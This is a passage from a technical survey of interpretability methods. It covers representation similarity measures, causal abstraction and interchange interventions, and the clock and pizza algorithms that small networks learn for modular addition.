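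This is a reasonable argument, but it means they chose a measure after seeing that another gave weaker support. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found a different problem, that larger models get higher scores by chance. If both tables contain only independent random numbers for n inputs and d units, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 with 1,024 units and 0.8 with 4,096. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The chance level for neighbour overlap is only about 10/1,023, or 0.01, regardless of width. Deeper models have a further advantage because researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score.

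To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one model's tables, so that images no longer match their captions, and find the highest score over all pairs of layers again. After many shuffles, they take the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if this is negative. For example, an observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

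They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same data as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes. Calibration reduced these to 0.45 and 0.39. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges. They also cite earlier evaluations, including one by Ding and colleagues in 2021, as warnings that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

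### Neighbours among millions

An input's nearest neighbours depend on how many other inputs are in the collection. Among 1,024 images, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle. Among millions, the nearest match in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it can be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, so fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Overlaps between two vision models or two language models were still between 0.35 and 0.62.

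The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection but always counted the nearest 1% as neighbours. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The trend for better language models to match vision models more closely also disappeared when the researchers counted only ten neighbours in a collection of a million pairs. With the original 1,024 pairs, recent language models did not follow this trend when the researchers measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they partly followed it on two older measures of language ability.

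Koepke and colleagues also compared vision and language models on another set of images with long captions. They used the similarity between pairs of vision models as a ceiling. CKA between vision and language reached 83–92% of this ceiling, but RSA reached only 51–58%. Three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. This is a milder version of the two-feature example, because CKA is high when the models match on a few large features, even if they differ on many small ones.

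*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap mixes up two questions. CKA takes in all the inputs and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close. The paper therefore introduces a measure that takes in all the inputs but doesn't require distances to agree. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs for each model, then counts how many links two models share. Larger models shared more links, and across the 204 pairs the measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with neighbour overlap.

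They then gave a shared link less weight if the models disagreed about its relative length. Under one rule, a disagreement of 10% reduced the weight to 0.39, and the average score fell to 35% of its original value. A similar rule for neighbours reduced the neighbour score to 39% of its original value. A stricter rule can only lower the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter. So the models seem to converge more on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are. But You and colleagues also used only 1,024 pairs, so Koepke's objection still applies, and both measures may reflect broad categories.

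*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that models trained separately on two kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world. The Procrustes distance between the models would then be 0, apart from differences in scale. The theorem doesn't establish whether existing models meet these conditions, but the paper suggests that it also helps explain why ordinary language models only partly match vision models.

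Current evidence suggests that vision and language models share a good deal of coarse structure. Whether they "converge" depends on how much detail the measure requires them to share.

### Comparing change over time

The measures so far compare activations but not how one state leads to the next. This is a serious omission for recurrent networks, which update the same units at every step. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA and a variant of canonical correlation grouped such networks by architecture, even when they had learned the same task. The networks might have used different methods, or the same method with differently shaped activations.

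Dynamical similarity analysis tries to separate these possibilities. For each network, we find the grid of numbers that best predicts the activations at one step from those at the step before. If A and B are the grids for two networks, the distance between them is the smallest value of

‖A − CBC⁻¹‖

over all rotations C. The rotation translates between the two networks' coordinates. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) uses this distance to compare recurrent networks trained to do arithmetic with remainders, which had learned a range of solutions.

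One rule of Subtract turns (x, y) into (x − y, y), and the other turns it into (x, y − x). Swapping the two coordinates turns either rule into the other, so the distance between them is 0, which seems right because both subtract one number from the other. If a network instead does three subtractions in each step, it turns (x, y) into (x − 3y, y). Its grid has entries 1, −3, 0 and 1 and length √11, while the grid for a single subtraction has length √3. No rotation changes these lengths, so the distance between the network and the single subtraction is at least √11 − √3, or about 1.6. Dynamical similarity therefore has the same difficulty with speed as the other ways of comparing traces.

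A single grid also can't describe all of Subtract, because the rule that applies depends on which number is larger. And the formula permits only rotations between the two networks' coordinates, so it treats a stretched copy of a network as different. *Beyond DSA* (2026) instead bases its comparison on conjugacy, which means that a reversible change of coordinates turns the steps of one system into the steps of the other. This again requires choosing which changes of coordinates to ignore, as Kornblith and colleagues had to.

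### Information that is present but unused

Two networks can also give the same outputs even though they are organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if a network handles what should be one function in several separate, redundant pieces. It is entangled if these pieces interfere with behaviours that should be independent of them. This is a hypothesis based on observations from research on evolved networks and artificial life, so the paper does not establish how common the problem is in large models.

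A small change to Subtract illustrates fracture. Suppose we write its rules out twice and use one copy when x is even and the other when x is odd. The outputs and traces stay the same. But if someone mistypes "<" as "≤" in the even copy, as in Typo, the program runs forever when the answer is even and still works when it is odd. In the original, the same mistake makes the program run forever whatever the answer is. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem similarly, as representations that are equivalent when we only observe them but not when we intervene.

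Activation tables have this limitation even for very simple networks. In the earlier example f(x) = relu(x) + 2 relu(−x), changing the output weight 2 to 0 makes the output 0 for all negative inputs. But the two units take the same values as before, so CKA between the old and new layers is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. The second unit's value still shows how negative the input is, but it no longer affects the output.

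Model stitching comes closer to testing whether a network uses the information in its activations. Huh and colleagues describe how researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can evidently use what the early layers provide. But this doesn't show that the first network's own later layers use the same information. In the small example, a network that combined the units from the version with output weight 0 and the output weights from the original would work perfectly. To find out whether a network uses a value, researchers have to change that value while the network runs and see whether the output changes.

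## Testing whether a network runs a given algorithm

An interchange intervention, or swap, runs a network on one input but replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Swaps can reveal differences that comparing activations misses. In the small network f(x) = relu(x) + 2 relu(−x), the two units hold 3 and 0 on the input 3, and 0 and 3 on the input −3. If we run the network on 3 but replace the second unit's value with its value from the run on −3, the output changes from 3 to 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. If we first change the second unit's output weight from 2 to 0, the units hold the same values as before, but the swap leaves the output at 3 because the network no longer uses the second unit.

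Causal abstraction uses many such swaps to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, divide the test into three stages:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones.
2. Choose an alignment map, which matches parts of the network with the variables.
3. Make corresponding swaps in the algorithm and the network, and check whether their outputs agree.

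### Adding three numbers

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. A person might compute s = a + b and then s + c. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and stores s in some group of its units, L.

We take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the algorithm, s is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. If we run the algorithm on the base but set s to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. For the network, we record the values of L on the source, then run the network on the base and overwrite L with the recorded values. If L holds a + b and the rest of the network uses it as the algorithm does, the network also outputs 12.

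The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this test succeeds for every pair of base and source inputs, and if a similar test succeeds for the part of the network that carries c. With 1,000 possible inputs there are a million pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample.

The swap with (4, 5, 6) is weak evidence on its own. Each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total from 6 to 12. The network would pass even if L held b + c. A source of (4, 5, 9) separates these hypotheses:

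| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. A random sample of interventions would quickly distinguish a + b from b + c, but could easily miss a network that departs from the algorithm only on rare inputs.

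An older method trains a small model, called a probe, to predict a + b from the values of L. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information the probe finds, and Geiger and colleagues construct a network where this happens. A swap directly tests whether the network uses L, because it can change the output only through later parts of the network that depend on L.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

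Few trained networks agree with an algorithm on every swap. The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy,

(swaps on which network and algorithm give the same output) / (swaps tested).

A network can run an algorithm to a greater or lesser degree, which researchers call approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues used swaps to study two language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The sentences contained many words like "every", "no" and "not", and the researchers already had an algorithm that labels such pairs by combining the relations between matching phrases. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was right on 88% of new pairs, and an older kind of network was right on 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed the algorithm's structure, while the other model didn't. The structure may have helped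 the BERT model succeed, but two models are too few to establish that.

A high score can also hide a poor choice of alignment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

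and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This happens only when p and q are both 1, so the network is always right.

Suppose we align h₁ with p, and take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Replacing the base's p with the source's in the algorithm gives "1 and 1", which is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and this is the only pair that fails, so the score is 15/16, or 94%.

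A network that always answered "false" would agree with the algorithm on 12 of the 16 swaps, or 75%. A score therefore means little until we know how high a network could score without following the algorithm.

### Learning the alignment map

The two hidden units hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates, the first equal to p and the second equal to q. If we swap the first coordinate, reapply the rotation to get values for the units, and let the network continue, all 16 swaps succeed, including the one that failed before.

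Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations by gradient descent. If h is the list of activations in a layer, a swap replaces it with

R⁻¹(P₀Rh(base) + P₁Rh(source)).

Here R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the coordinates aligned with the variable we are swapping, and P₀ keeps all the others. Training adjusts only R, not the network's own weights, to make the network agree with the algorithm on as many swaps as possible. Some coordinates can stay unassigned, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as holding activity irrelevant to the task.

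Geiger and colleagues tested the method on networks that received two pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if both pairs were equal or both were unequal. The natural algorithm has two variables, which record whether each pair is equal. In a network with 16 units per layer, the best rotation scored 100% for this algorithm in the first layer. A search through groups of individual units reached only 60%, where guessing gives 50%. An algorithm that only stored the first object scored at most 55% in any layer. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

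The same paper shows that even a perfect score can mislead. A BERT model learned to judge sentence pairs that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The researchers tested an algorithm with a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, and found a perfect match in the ninth layer. But a second learned rotation split the aligned coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model apparently stored both words there. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the outputs matched those of an algorithm that had already computed the relation. No such split worked in the task with four objects, which suggests that those networks did store whether a pair was equal.

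*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended distributed alignment search to large language models, according to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). The 2023 paper studied a model called Alpaca.

### Why the score is not a metric

Asiaee calls interchange intervention accuracy a "graded faithfulness metric". This is common usage, but the measure isn't a metric in the mathematical sense, because it applies in only one direction, from a detailed system to a simpler description. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this kind of simplification into three operations that each discard detail: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

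For example, let One-step be a program that adds a, b and c all at once, and let Left be one that computes a + b first. One-step is a perfect abstraction of Left, because One-step has no internal values to test by swapping. Left isn't an abstraction of One-step, because One-step has no internal value that matches a + b.

If we ignored the direction and used 1 minus the score as a distance, it would violate the triangle inequality. Let Right be a program that computes b + c first. Left and Right are both at distance 0 from One-step. If we align their internal sums, a swap gives a' + b' + c in Left and a + b' + c' in Right, where primes mark source values. These are equal only when a' + c = a + c', which is true for 6.7% of random digits. The distance between Left and Right is therefore about 0.93, although their distances to One-step add up to 0.

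The score also depends on which inputs and swaps the test uses. Before rotation, the network for "p and q" fails on one swap out of 16, so it scores 94% on all 16, 0% on that swap alone, and 100% on the other 15. If the alignment map may rotate the network's activations, the score on all 16 swaps rises to 100%.

With Subtract as the target algorithm, Renamed scores 100%. Typo never gives an output to compare, so it scores 0%, even though swapping values changes its later states just as it changes Subtract's until the two numbers are equal. Table has no value between its input and its output, so there is nothing to swap. In Remainder, one division replaces a different number of subtractions on different inputs, so no fixed alignment can match its first round with a particular round of Subtract. Renaming doesn't affect the score, nor should it, but there is no natural way to give Typo or Remainder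 partial credit.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

A rotation is a modest kind of alignment map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one, and networks might store some information in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore ask what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

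- the possible inputs can be put in a list, which may be infinite;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in each layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because swaps create combinations that no single input produces. The map has to turn each combination back into activations, and if the map is unrestricted, we can choose which ones. In the addition example, we can send "s from (4, 5, 6) and the rest from (1, 2, 3)" to any unused activations that make the network output 12. There are always enough of these. Networks are continuous, so very small changes to activations that give 12 still give 12, which leaves more candidates than any list can contain, while the possible swaps can be listed. The resulting map contains the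 right answer to every swap, much like the maps in the triviality arguments about rocks and counters.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so it doesn't apply to untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues studied those by experiment. They returned to the task with four objects, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network trained as an alignment map. In a trained network, the natural algorithm's score fell sharply in the third layer with rotations but was nearly perfect in every layer with the more flexible map, so the algorithm's apparent location depended on the map. The most flexible map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

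They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task, but flexible maps gave a perfect score for untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, while one flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

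An untrained model can't be following the algorithm in any useful sense, so its perfect score must come from the map. The map receives activations that still contain the whole sentence, and training adjusts it to send them wherever they make the model produce the right name. Such a score mainly shows that the information is present and that the model can produce each answer.

In the experiments, flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. In the task with four objects, the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the reversible network. Sutter and colleagues found evidence that the information was still there and suspect that their map wasn't powerful enough to use it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

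### Many explanations for one small network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check a large share of the possible explanations by computer. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

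Several formulas compute "exclusive or" from simpler operations. One checks that "p or q" is true and "p and q" is false. Another checks whether either "p but not q" or "q but not p" is true. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas of limited depth. They tested two of them on the small network, trying all groups of units as locations for the intermediate values. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 successful alignments in total.

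The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then trying to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

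These totals overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know which algorithm a network runs. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but the location may not matter to that person. "Exclusive or" also has only four inputs apart from random noise, so there are few swaps on which two algorithms could give different results. But the two formulas are different methods, and both got a perfect score on the same network. If both are at distance 0 from the network, the score can't determine which one the network follows.

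It is unclear whether the problem persists in large models, because nobody can enumerate their circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

### How to remove the rest of a network

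A circuit's test score depends on how researchers treat the units outside it. Méloux and colleagues delete those units, in effect setting their outputs to 0. Causal scrubbing, which Asiaee lists as related to causal abstraction, instead gives units values from runs on other inputs.

A proposed circuit's score can depend on how we replace the values of the units outside it. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two units is above 5. The first unit varies between −4 and 4 and is positive exactly when the answer should be "yes". The second unit is always 5. To test whether the first unit alone is the circuit, we replace the second unit's value. If we use its value on another input, it is still 5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we use 0, the sum never exceeds 4 and the network always answers "no", so the circuit scores 50% when half the right answers are "yes".

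Each score suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to know which units carry information about the input can ignore a unit that never changes, but someone who wants a smaller network that works on its own can't. Scores from studies that remove units in different ways therefore aren't directly comparable, even if both are percentages of correct answers.

### Which maps to allow

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Their own results partly support this. With linear maps, the Pythia model's score rose during training roughly as its performance did, and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may have learned part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively more convincing but admit they can't justify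 the intuition formally.

The restriction is risky because some networks store the relevant variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, in which the direction of an activation vector records a symbol and its magnitude records the symbol's position. They write that nobody has yet found a non-linear example in a pretrained large language model. But a linear test would miss one, so a low linear score is weak evidence that a network doesn't run an algorithm.

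Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with other names. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way, however. The high scores for untrained networks also came from examples held out of the map's training, and in the sentence task the problem appeared only when the names were new.

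Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, which shows how much of a score the map can produce by itself. Geiger and colleagues included this control in the original study of distributed alignment search. On the task with four objects, rotations couldn't raise the score of small random networks above chance, but they could when the layers had vastly more units than the input had numbers, because more units gave the search more random structure to exploit. A score of 90% on a trained network is much better evidence if it comes from a rotation that gets 50% on a random network than if it comes from a flexible map that gets 80%.

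Méloux and colleagues consider preferring the simplest explanation, but simplicity couldn't single one out in their networks. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They further suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or judging it by several tests at once. One could also accept that several explanations are valid, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions.

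### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They define whether a network runs an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They argue that even when any map is permitted, a successful one is useful for controlling the network, because it shows which change to the network will change one variable of the algorithm and leave the others alone.

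They illustrate a drawback of this view with a circuit for the task with four objects. The natural algorithm computes whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal, then compares the results. Their alternative circuit computes whether the first pair is equal and, separately, the final answer. It never stores whether the second pair is equal, but the other two values determine this. If the first pair is equal and the answer is "yes", for example, the second pair must be equal too. A reversible recoding therefore turns the alternative circuit into the natural algorithm.

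Under the most permissive definition, the alternative circuit runs the natural algorithm. But to imitate setting "the first pair is equal" to false, we have to both overwrite a value and replace the rule that computes the final answer with one that looks only at the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that many people would deny this is the same algorithm. They think that intuition is really about whether the algorithm explains the circuit's behaviour well.

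In their view, an explanation is good mostly because it predicts behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces match in the same way. If she uses the natural algorithm and can distinguish up from down, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the algorithm described her behaviour only on the original test. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task. If the task is to judge whether a price falls in a given range, a changed version might give the price in Turkish lira.

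They also write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks, but that is true only for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the natural algorithm, Sutter and colleagues learned maps that scored almost perfectly, so we can't assume that bad maps are hard to find.

The defence is convincing as an account of what explanations are for, but even if we accept it, the unrestricted score isn't a useful distance. If every network that solves a task is at distance 0 from every algorithm for it, the score compares only outputs. To get a useful distance, we have to choose which maps to permit, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right choice to vary with the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

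When a network makes mistakes, we must also decide whether to include them in the algorithm we say it runs. Suppose it follows the natural algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as equal. We can describe it as following the natural algorithm imperfectly, or as perfectly following another algorithm that contains this exception. The second description gets a higher score, but the first is simpler, lets us call the exception an error, and may better predict what the network will do after more training. If we chose by score alone, we would favour algorithms that include every mistake the network makes.

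### Networks whose algorithm is known

Disputes about the score would be easier to settle with networks whose algorithm nobody doubts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one way to make them, interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until swaps in the network have the same effects as swaps in a chosen algorithm. This is close to the penalty that Matthew Barnett wanted. Researchers choose the alignment between the network and the algorithm before training, so a flexible map can't create the agreement afterwards.

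Another way is to write a program and translate it into a network's weights. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, did this with RASP, a small programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. From each program they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights but the same method. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

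Sun and Toneva wanted to tell whether two networks use the same method without having to identify it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate this with a score called congruity:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second network, where closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
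3. Do the same with the two networks' roles exchanged.
4. Repeat with new variants, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the number of times the answer was "yes" and n is the number of repetitions.

If the networks use the same method, each should be no closer to its own variant than to the other network, so each check has about an even chance of going either way. With two checks per repetition, s/n and congruity are then both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

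Among the 600 networks, congruity was high between those built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. This is encouraging for a graded measure, because most people would also say that two ways of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting. Congruity also treats the two networks symmetrically, unlike interchange intervention accuracy.

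Sun and Toneva then compared how trained language models complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. This test is also less conclusive than the one with written programs, because the "known" answers came from other interpretability research.

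Congruity relies on linear similarity, so it has some of the same difficulties as comparing activations. It also depends on how the variants are made. If researchers change too little, every variant will be very close to its original, and two networks that use the same method will seem different.

The scale is hard to interpret across tasks too. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48, slightly higher than the average between two programs that both sort a list. Congruity was higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend more on grammar, so differences within one experiment may still be informative.

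Even the definition of equivalence depends on the chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva speak of "interpretations" instead of algorithms because an interpretation belongs to a particular level. They argue that defining equivalence without choosing a level leads to pathological results.

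## Modular addition: one set of networks, conflicting verdicts

Sun and Toneva knew which networks shared a method because they had written the programs. When a network learns its own method, researchers have to identify that method before they can compare it with another. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. If p is 12, then 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock face.

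Researchers often choose a prime such as 59 or 113 for p. With 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so they can test a network on every pair, and the networks are small enough that they can inspect every weight. The task first attracted attention because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and becomes accurate on new ones only much later. Researchers disagree about whether different networks use the same method for modular addition, although *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the learned method as fully reverse-engineered.

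### The clock and the pizza

These networks usually place the numbers on circles. On each circle, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. A network typically uses several circles with different frequencies. It then gives each possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest score.

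Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers turn addition into rotation. The network combines the coordinates of a and b using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

This gives the point for a + b. On a single circle, the score for c is then

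cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. This is the "clock" method. It needs to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that mixes information from different inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one network with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always mixes the two inputs equally and so can't multiply them. The second network learned another method. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

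cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, and these lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. Because the midpoint may be on either side of the centre, the network takes absolute values, which need only two relu units, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). It can then use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to get a score of about

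|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can make the gap between the top two scores very small. For p = 59, k = 1 and a − b = 29, the two points are almost opposite each other and the factor is about 0.03. This reduces the gap from about 0.0057 to 0.00015, so a slight inaccuracy elsewhere could produce a wrong answer. A circle with k = 2 solves the problem for this pair, because its factor is 0.999.

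Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles. With a single circle, the pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy dropped to zero for particular values of a − b. Removing circles didn't make the clock network fail in this way. With three circles, the pizza network was right on 91.4% of pairs and the clock network on all of them. With all their circles, both networks always give the right answer, so a distance that compares only their answers would be 0.

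### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the methods into two measures. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score for c responds to small changes in the points for a and b. The gradient with respect to each point gives the direction to move it that raises the score fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for a and b, averaged over many choices of a, b and c.

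The pizza method uses only the midpoint, so moving either point has the same effect and the measure is 1. In the clock formula, the two gradients point in the directions w(c − b) and w(c − a), so the cosine of the angle between them is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention. The second network clearly doesn't use the pizza method, but it isn't very close to the pure clock formula either.

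Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the right answer depends on a − b. It is

(average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

The measure is 0 for the pizza formula, because the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the two inputs. It is 0/0 for the clock formula, because the right answer's score is always 1. The measure works on real clock networks only because their scores vary for reasons outside the formula. Its value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

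When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. They describe a distance irrelevance of up to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher values as typical of clocks, but they set the cut-off between the two at 0.6. A network at 0.5 is therefore typical of a clock by their description but falls on the pizza side of their cut-off.

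How well a formula fits the scores is a less reliable test than it seems, because the wrong formula can also fit well. After Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated by the other. The extra factor has an average of 2/π and an average square of 1/2, so the share explained is (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81.

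### Networks in between

To see when each method appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. They replaced the grid of attention weights M with

αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. Setting α to 0 gives constant attention, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary attention. As α rose, the networks shifted fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks, and in wider networks the shift came at a higher α. Some networks had intermediate values on the two measures. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may use the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others, in which case asking which one method the network uses has no good answer.

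Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict test for circular structure, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this structure "a robust empirical regularity" in studies of modular addition. Among transformers with two to four layers, 6% to 12% passed. In the networks that failed, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' methods for future study.

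### A more abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us work out some remainders from those left by smaller divisors. For example, if a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must leave remainder 10 when divided by 91. Each of the first two remainders rules out most of the numbers from 0 to 90, and only 10 fits both.

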